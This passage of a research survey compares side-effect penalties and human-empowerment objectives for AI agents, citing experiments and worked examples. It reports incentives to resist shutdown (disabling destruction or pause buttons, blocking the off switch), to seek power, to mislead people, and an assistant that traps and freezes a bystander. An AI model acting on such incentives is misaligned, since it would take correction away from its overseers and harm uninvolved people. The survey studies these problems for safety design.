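| Stepwise inaction | leaves it | keeps it safe | keeps it movable | no result |

After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the agent is penalised until the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Another danger of penalising only losses is that the agent has a reason to prevent itself from being switched off, since that would take away options. Agents penalised for gains as well as losses did not interfere with the off switch, but penalising gains also discourages an agent from making improvements.

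These results are close to a best case because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty weights with information that a designer who needs a penalty for a real task would not have. For each penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest score on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted.

The stepwise baseline, which did best in the table, fails elsewhere. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the baseline at that moment has the door shut. One step later the open door is part of the baseline, so closing it does not reduce the agent's penalty. The owner would want the agent to offset its action by closing the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing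 baseline permits the good kind of offsetting and prevents the bad kind.

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. The reward counts only tasks that the agent could also have carried out if it had done nothing. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Agents that computed the reward exactly caused no side effects and did not touch the sushi. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes. On that puzzle, agents that approximated the reward with a neural network caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for agents without the reward.

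Larger environments have given mixed results. SafeLife is a set of tasks based on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which patterns grow and change by themselves. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a simple penalty on differences from the starting state. The penalty almost always reduced performance. It also made agents less safe in tasks where new patterns kept appearing, because they destroyed those patterns to restore the starting state. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in SafeLife without reducing task performance.

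All these penalties become harder to use as the environment becomes more sensitive to the agent's actions. If moving changes the weather a month later, almost every action leads to a state very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect that a heavy penalty would then stop the agent from doing anything, while a light one would fail to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the distant effects of their actions. A penalty in bits would have the same problem if its target included the weather.

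### Agents that seek empowerment

When researchers include empowerment in a reward, they usually add it as a bonus to make agents explore. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, maximises a form of empowerment that favours actions with a causal effect on the task reward. Such a bonus gives an agent the opposite incentive to a penalty on its influence.

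Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that maximising empowerment leads directly to power-seeking. Turner developed the usual explanation, that agents seek power as a means because more options help with almost any goal. Hayashi and Takahashi add that an agent may seek power for its own sake. If two regions offer the same immediate reward but one leaves more actions open, an agent that maximises empowerment goes to that one because it has more control there, while an agent that cares only about the immediate reward has no preference.

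For an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus, this follows almost from the definition. Hayashi and Takahashi also make a bolder claim about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and plans perfectly. Their argument goes through Self-AIXI, an approximation that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. They write a variational estimate of its empowerment as

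$$\text{estimate} = \text{mutual information} - \text{gap}$$

where the gap is the divergence between the optimal policy and the one the agent has learned. Learning closes the gap, so the estimate rises, and they conclude that a perfect agent maximises empowerment.

That conclusion is too strong, because closing the gap makes the estimate equal to the mutual information without increasing the mutual information itself. The equation therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to move to states where it has more influence. The paper has no experiments, so its case for power-seeking is persuasive only for agents whose designers deliberately reward empowerment or something like it.

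### Transfer entropy as a reward term

Researchers have tried transfer entropy in rewards with both signs, but in the direction from the world to the agent. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a robot the reward

$$r + \phi \, T_{\text{other} \to \text{robot}}$$

where the transfer entropy runs from another player's past actions to the robot's present action. It measures how much the robot responds to the other player. With a positive weight $\phi$ the robot becomes more responsive, and with a negative weight it learns to ignore what others do.

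The test was a game in a corridor 11 squares long and 5 wide. Two players start at opposite ends and advance one row per turn, going left, right or straight ahead. Each has a secret goal, either to meet the other player or to pass by. If the goals match, both players succeed or both fail; otherwise exactly one succeeds. Jiang and colleagues trained robots with weights of 10, 0 and −10. The table shows how a simulated partner with weight 0 did against each robot.

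| Robot's weight | Success when goals match | Partner's success when goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% | 63.4% |
| 0 | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| −10 | 51.4% | 51.0% |

A responsive robot was easier to cooperate with and easier to beat. Two responsive robots together succeeded 91.7% of the time when their goals matched, compared with an expected 50% for random play. But the negative weight did not always hurt cooperation. With partners that followed fixed rules, robots with weight −10 succeeded in 60% to 70% of games with matching goals, while robots with weight 0 succeeded in 43% to 45%.

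The effects were weaker when people played. In a screen version of the game, 26 participants played 100 rounds against each robot. When goals matched, their odds of success against the unresponsive robot were 0.80 times their odds against the responsive one, a significant difference ($p = 0.022$). Neither robot differed significantly from the one with weight 0. Another 21 participants walked towards a real robot, for 80 rounds with each of the two non-zero weights. The ratio was similar, at 0.81, but fell just short of significance ($p = 0.057$). When goals differed, the responsive robot gave people no significant advantage in either version. The human data therefore support a difference between strongly responsive and strongly unresponsive robots, but do not show that including the added term is better than omitting it.

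The corridor robots' reward may also not have been transfer entropy. Jiang and colleagues estimate how a robot would act without information about the other player by averaging each action's learned scores over everything the other player might have done, then converting the averages into probabilities. The correct method is to convert the scores first and then average the probabilities. Suppose that in one of two equally likely situations the robot's scores for left and right are 10 and 0, and in the other both are 0. With the standard conversion, their method gives an average of −0.44 bits, but transfer entropy can never be negative. In a later driving test, Jiang and colleagues average the probabilities.

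That test used a simulated highway where the robot car had to match the speed of traffic, avoid collisions and keep to the right. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight from −10 to 10 and trained 30 cars at each setting. Positive weights produced cars that drove faster, followed others more closely and crashed more often. Moderate negative weights produced slower cars that kept their distance, which looks like a reduction in side effects. Below −4, the collision rate rose again, apparently because the cars had begun to ignore the traffic around them.

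Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, always penalise transfer entropy, again from the state of the world to the agent's actions. The agent minimises

$$\text{task cost} + \beta \, T_{\text{state} \to \text{action}}$$

so $\beta$ is the price of each bit of information about the world that it uses. This makes sense for a controller that receives its sensor readings over a slow or expensive connection, since transfer entropy approximates the data rate the controller needs. Tanaka and colleagues solve the problem with a generalised Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and apply it to finding a way through a maze and to the limits on how much work an engine can extract from heat.

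As a penalty on side effects, it would do harm. Imagine that a vase stands on the left or the right of a corridor with equal odds, and that a robot must walk down one side. Avoiding the vase every time takes 1 bit of information. If a broken vase costs $c$, the policy with the lowest total cost breaks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{c/\beta}}$$

When the penalty per bit is a quarter of the loss from a broken vase, the robot breaks about 6% of vases. When the two are equal, it breaks a third of them, and as the penalty rises further, the share approaches one half. The robot breaks more vases because the penalty discourages it from looking where it is going.

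### Information flow and causal strength

A brief literature search turned up no trial of information flow or causal strength as a side-effect penalty. The closest relative is a measure that Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, call causal action influence. For a state $s$ and one object $j$, it is

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s)$$

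where $S'_j$ is the object's next state and $A$ is an action chosen at random, with every possible action equally likely. Seitzer and colleagues show that this is a version of Janzing and colleagues' causal strength for a single state. It can never exceed the agent's one-step empowerment over the object, and it is easier to compute because it needs no search for the best action frequencies.

Seitzer and colleagues estimate an agent's influence on an object by training a neural network to predict the object's next state from the current state and the action, and then comparing the predictions for many random actions. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up objects, they used the estimate to detect when the arm could affect the object. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a simpler rule based on physical contact scored 0.77. They then used the measure to speed up learning,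 partly by rewarding the arm for reaching situations where it could affect the object.

A designer could instead subtract the measure as a penalty. Because the actions in the formula are random, a robot could not avoid the penalty by being certain to break the vase. But the penalty would be the same whether the robot smashed a vase within its reach or backed away from it, since the measure depends on the situation and not on the action the robot takes. The penalty would keep robots away from vases, which might be enough in the example of the bucket of water among the electronics. But a robot that had to work near a vase would still gain by breaking it, because that would end the robot's influence over the vase. Because the formula weights all actions equally, the penalty would also be very small if only one of the robot's many possible actions would break the vase, as in the earlier example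 of an agent with 100 actions.

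## Protecting people's influence instead of limiting the agent's

A robot that breaks a vase gives up its own influence over the vase, which is why a penalty on the robot's empowerment can reward the breakage. The vase's owner loses influence too, and a designer can measure that loss instead. The calculation is the same as before, but the input is now the person's actions, and the robot becomes part of the environment. If the robot chooses action $a_r$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$, the person's channel is

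$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $s'$ is the next state. The capacity of this channel is the person's empowerment. The robot's side effect is the amount by which that capacity falls below its value under some baseline, such as the robot doing nothing.

An owner who can either keep a vase or smash it has 1 bit of empowerment over it. A robot that is certain to smash the vase reduces this to 0 bits, whereas a penalty on realised flow was zero for the same robot. Random interference also reduces empowerment. If a robot reverses the setting of someone's light switch half the time, the person's empowerment over the light falls from 1 bit to 0, and if it does so a tenth of the time, to 0.53 bits. But if the robot reverses the setting every time, the person still has 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the reversal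 could get the light they wanted.

### From Asimov's laws to AI assistants

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that robots should protect people's empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani doubt that a robot could apply such rules, since even lawyers argue over what counts as "harm". They add that an emergency stop can be dangerous when a robot has to act to prevent an injury. Under their alternative, the robot maintains both its own empowerment and the person's, and responds to what the person does. An injury takes away options, so the robot has a reason to prevent injuries even without a definition of harm. They treat these heuristics as secondary to the robot's main task and do not offer them as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

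In 2020 *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, by Yuqing Du and colleagues, added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that it replaced the capacity with a substitute, the diversity of the states in which the person might end up. Du and colleagues measured this diversity by the variance of those states after random actions, which can rank situations differently from capacity. In a corridor of 11 squares, with equal odds for each reachable square, someone who can reach only the two ends has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while someone who can reach every square has a variance of 10 and an empowerment of 3.46 bits. Later work counted reachable states or trained neural networks to estimate the influence of a person's actions. These studies either tested one assistant with one person or treated anyone else present as an opponent.

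### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander. Their test environments are small grids with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a user whom the assistant is supposed to help, and a second person. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal square, in some grids after first touching a key. The two are not competing, because both can stand on the goal at once. Yang and colleagues first trained the simulated people while the assistant acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which did not know anyone's goal, to maximise one of four quantities:

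| Objective | What the assistant tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Mutual information between the user's actions and later state |
| Variance | Spread of the user's final states |
| Discrete choice | Number of different states the user can reach |
| Entropic choice | Entropy of the user's final state |

All four assume that the user moves at random, so the first is a lower bound on the user's capacity. It is not a lower bound on the influence that the user's own behaviour achieves, although Yang and colleagues call it one, because a purposeful user may convey fewer bits than a random one. The last two can count random outcomes as if the user had chosen them. For example, if a lift takes people to a random floor whichever button they press, its passengers have many reachable states and high entropy but 0 bits of empowerment.

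The assistant's abilities differed across four example grids. It could push and pull neighbouring boxes, only push them, move any box from a distance, or move any box and also freeze the bystander for four steps. In every grid and under every objective, the assistant increased the user's influence and reduced the bystander's. In the first grid, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. It could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did. The assistant that could only push helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so increasingly often during training, presumably because people in these grids cannot walk through each other and a frozen bystander stays out of the way.

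Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals in the first grid to make 110 variants. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there. This result overstates how common the problem is, because every variant kept the original grid's walls, boxes and starting positions, with a narrow hallway and the user boxed into a corner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a later version of the study that generated whole environments at random and found disempowerment in 27% to 56% of them.

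An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 variants where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference in the rest. (The main text says it rose in 52%, but the counts in the appendix imply 48%.) The gains were small, leaving the bystander's empowerment about 2% above its level with a random assistant. The bystander's reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly. In the original grid, however, both people did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of being assisted.

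### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a problem that occurs even with one person. Capacity counts every difference that a person could make, including those nobody would want to make. In their example, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. In each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either make the switches work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

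When the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable options at each of three steps: seven flips and waiting. That gives $8^3 = 512$ possible courses of events, or 9 bits. When the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

| What works | Capacity | Information about the person's goal | Chance of reaching the goal |
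|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore block the doors. The difference grows without limit as the board gets more switches or the person gets more steps. It remains if we count only final states instead of whole courses of events, because there are 64 possible switch settings, or 6 bits, and only five possible locations, or 2.32 bits.

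#### The chain of bounds

The third column of the table is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. It is the mutual information $I(G;\xi \mid s)$ between the person's goal $G$ and the course of events $\xi$ that follows from state $s$, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that it lies between two other quantities and the person's capacity $\mathfrak{E}(s)$:

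$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Here $I(A \to \xi \mid s)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the course of events, and $B(s)$ is a minimum that follows from how often the person succeeds. The three inequalities hold for different reasons:

1. An observer can guess the goal by seeing which goal came true. The more often people attain their goals, the more often this guess is right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the accuracy of the guess into bits.
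2. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
3. The person's real behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines capacity.

Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals, no course of events satisfies two of them, and the person attains the chosen goal with average probability $c$. If $c$ is at least $1/N$, the minimum is

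$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2 (N-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. If $c$ is smaller, the minimum is 0 bits.

Suppose a lift has buttons for two floors. It takes people to the floor they press 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. The capacity is 0.9 bits, and so is the goal revelation, because an observer learns the passenger's goal unless the lift breaks down. The guaranteed minimum is $1 - h(0.9) = 0.53$ bits. If someone swaps the wires behind the buttons and passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want, they never get there, and the minimum falls to 0 bits. Capacity and goal revelation are still 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the passenger's goal just as well as before. High revelation therefore does not show that people get what they want, and capacity can be high even when their goals make no difference to the outcome.

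Revelation can also be low because different goals lead people to do the same things. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching a person can reveal at most 1 bit about their goal.

#### How often the measures disagree

The switchboard and the lift are deliberately awkward cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated ordinary ones. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state the person chose one of eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve that goal.

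Over the 50,000 states, capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the guaranteed minimum 0.274 bits. The same state had the highest capacity and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result to a coin flip. The state with the most revelation ranked, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity. Capacity was thus a good guide in these environments, though the two rankings agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the environments also favoured capacity because they contained no useless switches or swapped wires.

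#### A monitor for deployed systems

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum that an operator could estimate from logs. Let $P$ be the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and let $Q$ be the average share of all candidate goals that a session satisfies, whether anyone wanted them or not. If every goal is equally likely, then, with $h$ as above,

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \ge -P \log_2 Q - (1-P) \log_2 (1-Q) - h(P)$$

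With eight candidate goals, an 80% success rate and an average of two goals satisfied per session, $Q$ is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.96 bits. The formula would still give 0.42 bits if people never reached their own goal but sessions satisfied two others, so an operator must also check that $P$ is larger than $Q$. The log also has to record what each person was trying to do, and many logs do not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using the figure only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for a high score would corrupt the measurement.

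### Measuring the goals that people can reach

If the concern is whether people can get what they want, a designer could measure that directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal $g$, $C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would reach it from state $s$ if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is

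$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, adding a goal that the person cannot reach must change nothing, and a person's power over two unconnected situations must be the sum of the power over each.

Someone who can choose reliably among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, which equals the capacity. The measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person chooses between two coin tosses, one deciding between outcomes 1 and 2 and the other between outcomes 3 and 4. The capacity is 1 bit, because the choice of coin determines which pair the outcome comes from. But the person can reach each outcome with probability at most $\frac12$, so with $\zeta = 2$ the sum is $4 \times \frac14 = 1$ and the power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

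The choice of $\zeta$ can change which of two situations ranks higher. In an earlier example, one state offered a reliable choice between two outcomes, and another offered three outcomes, each of which the agent could reach 80% of the time. The reliable choice is worth 1 bit under any $\zeta$. The three-outcome choice is worth 1.10 bits with $\zeta = 1.5$ and 0.94 bits with $\zeta = 2$, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour.

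#### Several people and later times

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $I_h(s)$ is the power of person $h$ and a larger $\xi$ gives more weight to those with the least. Take two people with 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$. Their combined power is 0 bits. If a robot removed one person's last choice and gave the other 10 bits, the combined power would be slightly below zero, so the robot would have no reason to make the trade. A robot that maximised the plain sum, as in the remedy that Yang and colleagues tested, would make it, because the sum would rise from 2 bits to 10.

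A similar formula combines people's power over time into a long-term figure. A robot can maximise this figure or treat it as a limit while pursuing a task of its own. In one version of the limit, an action is permissible only if its expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping people's combined power at its present level for ever. Such a limit is the counterpart of a side-effect penalty. Heitzig and Potham warn that there may be situations where no available action satisfies it.

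The experimental evidence is limited. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small grid where a locked door separated one person from a goal. The robot did not know the goal, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Because the grid had only one person, the test could not show whether the rule for combining people's power protects bystanders.

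#### What the measure assumes about people

The robot needs a list of what people might want, though it does not need to know what they want at the moment. How the list divides up goals affects the result, just as the list of actions affected effective information. Suppose someone can reliably make seven kinds of tea or leave the house. Locking the front door reduces the person's power from 3 bits to 2.81 if the list counts each tea as a separate goal, but from 1 bit to 0 if it counts tea as a single goal.

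Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest a version without a separate list, in which every possible continuation of events counts as a goal. But that version again counts control over useless switches. In the switchboard example, without discounting, it gives about 9.2 bits when the switches work and 4.8 when the doors do. The original measure leaves the switches out only because someone has decided that rooms are goals and switch settings are not.

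The robot also needs a model of how people act when they pursue a goal, including their mistakes. Modelling mistakes helps when, for example, a robot decides how many options to offer someone who is more likely to pick the wrong one from a longer menu. With one setting of Heitzig and Potham's model, the person picks the intended option 60% of the time from a menu of 6 and 7% of the time from a menu of 100. The person's power is about 1.1 bits with the short menu and −1.05 bits with the long one. An error-free menu of 100 has a capacity of 6.64 bits, so a robot that maximised capacity would offer as many options as it could.

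The robot also has reason to check its orders, because people make mistakes. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, asking for confirmation once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the added delay.

Other incentives are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If someone had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot would leave a pause button working only if it expected the button to be pressed in fewer than about one in 11 steps. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if these helped them attain more of their goals. A robot that maximised people's capacity over a long period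 would have the same incentive to stay switched on, since its help would add to their capacity too.

### The case for capacity

Calculating capacity requires neither a list of goals nor a model of how people pursue them, so a robot has fewer assumptions to get wrong or exploit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximising goal attainment can manipulate which goals its score depends on. Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", in which a robot's models of the world and of people are convenient but inaccurate. A robot would not change people's capacity by misleading them about each other, because capacity does not depend on what they believe.

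The case of the swapped lift buttons is also a weaker objection than it looks, because it assumes that passengers never notice the swap. Most people would press the other button after a ride or two, and capacity correctly shows that the lift can still take them where they want to go. If the wiring changed at random before every ride, learning would not help, and the capacity would be 0 bits.

The useless switches are a more serious problem. A designer can leave them out of the target variable and count only the room in which the person ends up. Capacity is then 0 bits when the doors are blocked and 2.32 bits when they work. Like writing a list of goals, this requires a judgement about what matters, but a coarser one, because the designer has to choose only the variable and not the values someone might want it to take.

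Limiting losses of capacity is also safer than maximising capacity. Suppose the robot could leave both the doors and the switches working, and the person could still flip switches after entering a room. There would then be 1,280 possible courses of events, giving the person a capacity of 10.32 bits. Blocking the doors would reduce this by 1.32 bits, so a rule against any loss would forbid it. But by the same measure, freezing the switches would be five times as bad, with a loss of 6.62 bits. The rule would also allow the robot to block the doors if it added three more useless switches to the board, since the person's capacity would then be 10.38 bits.
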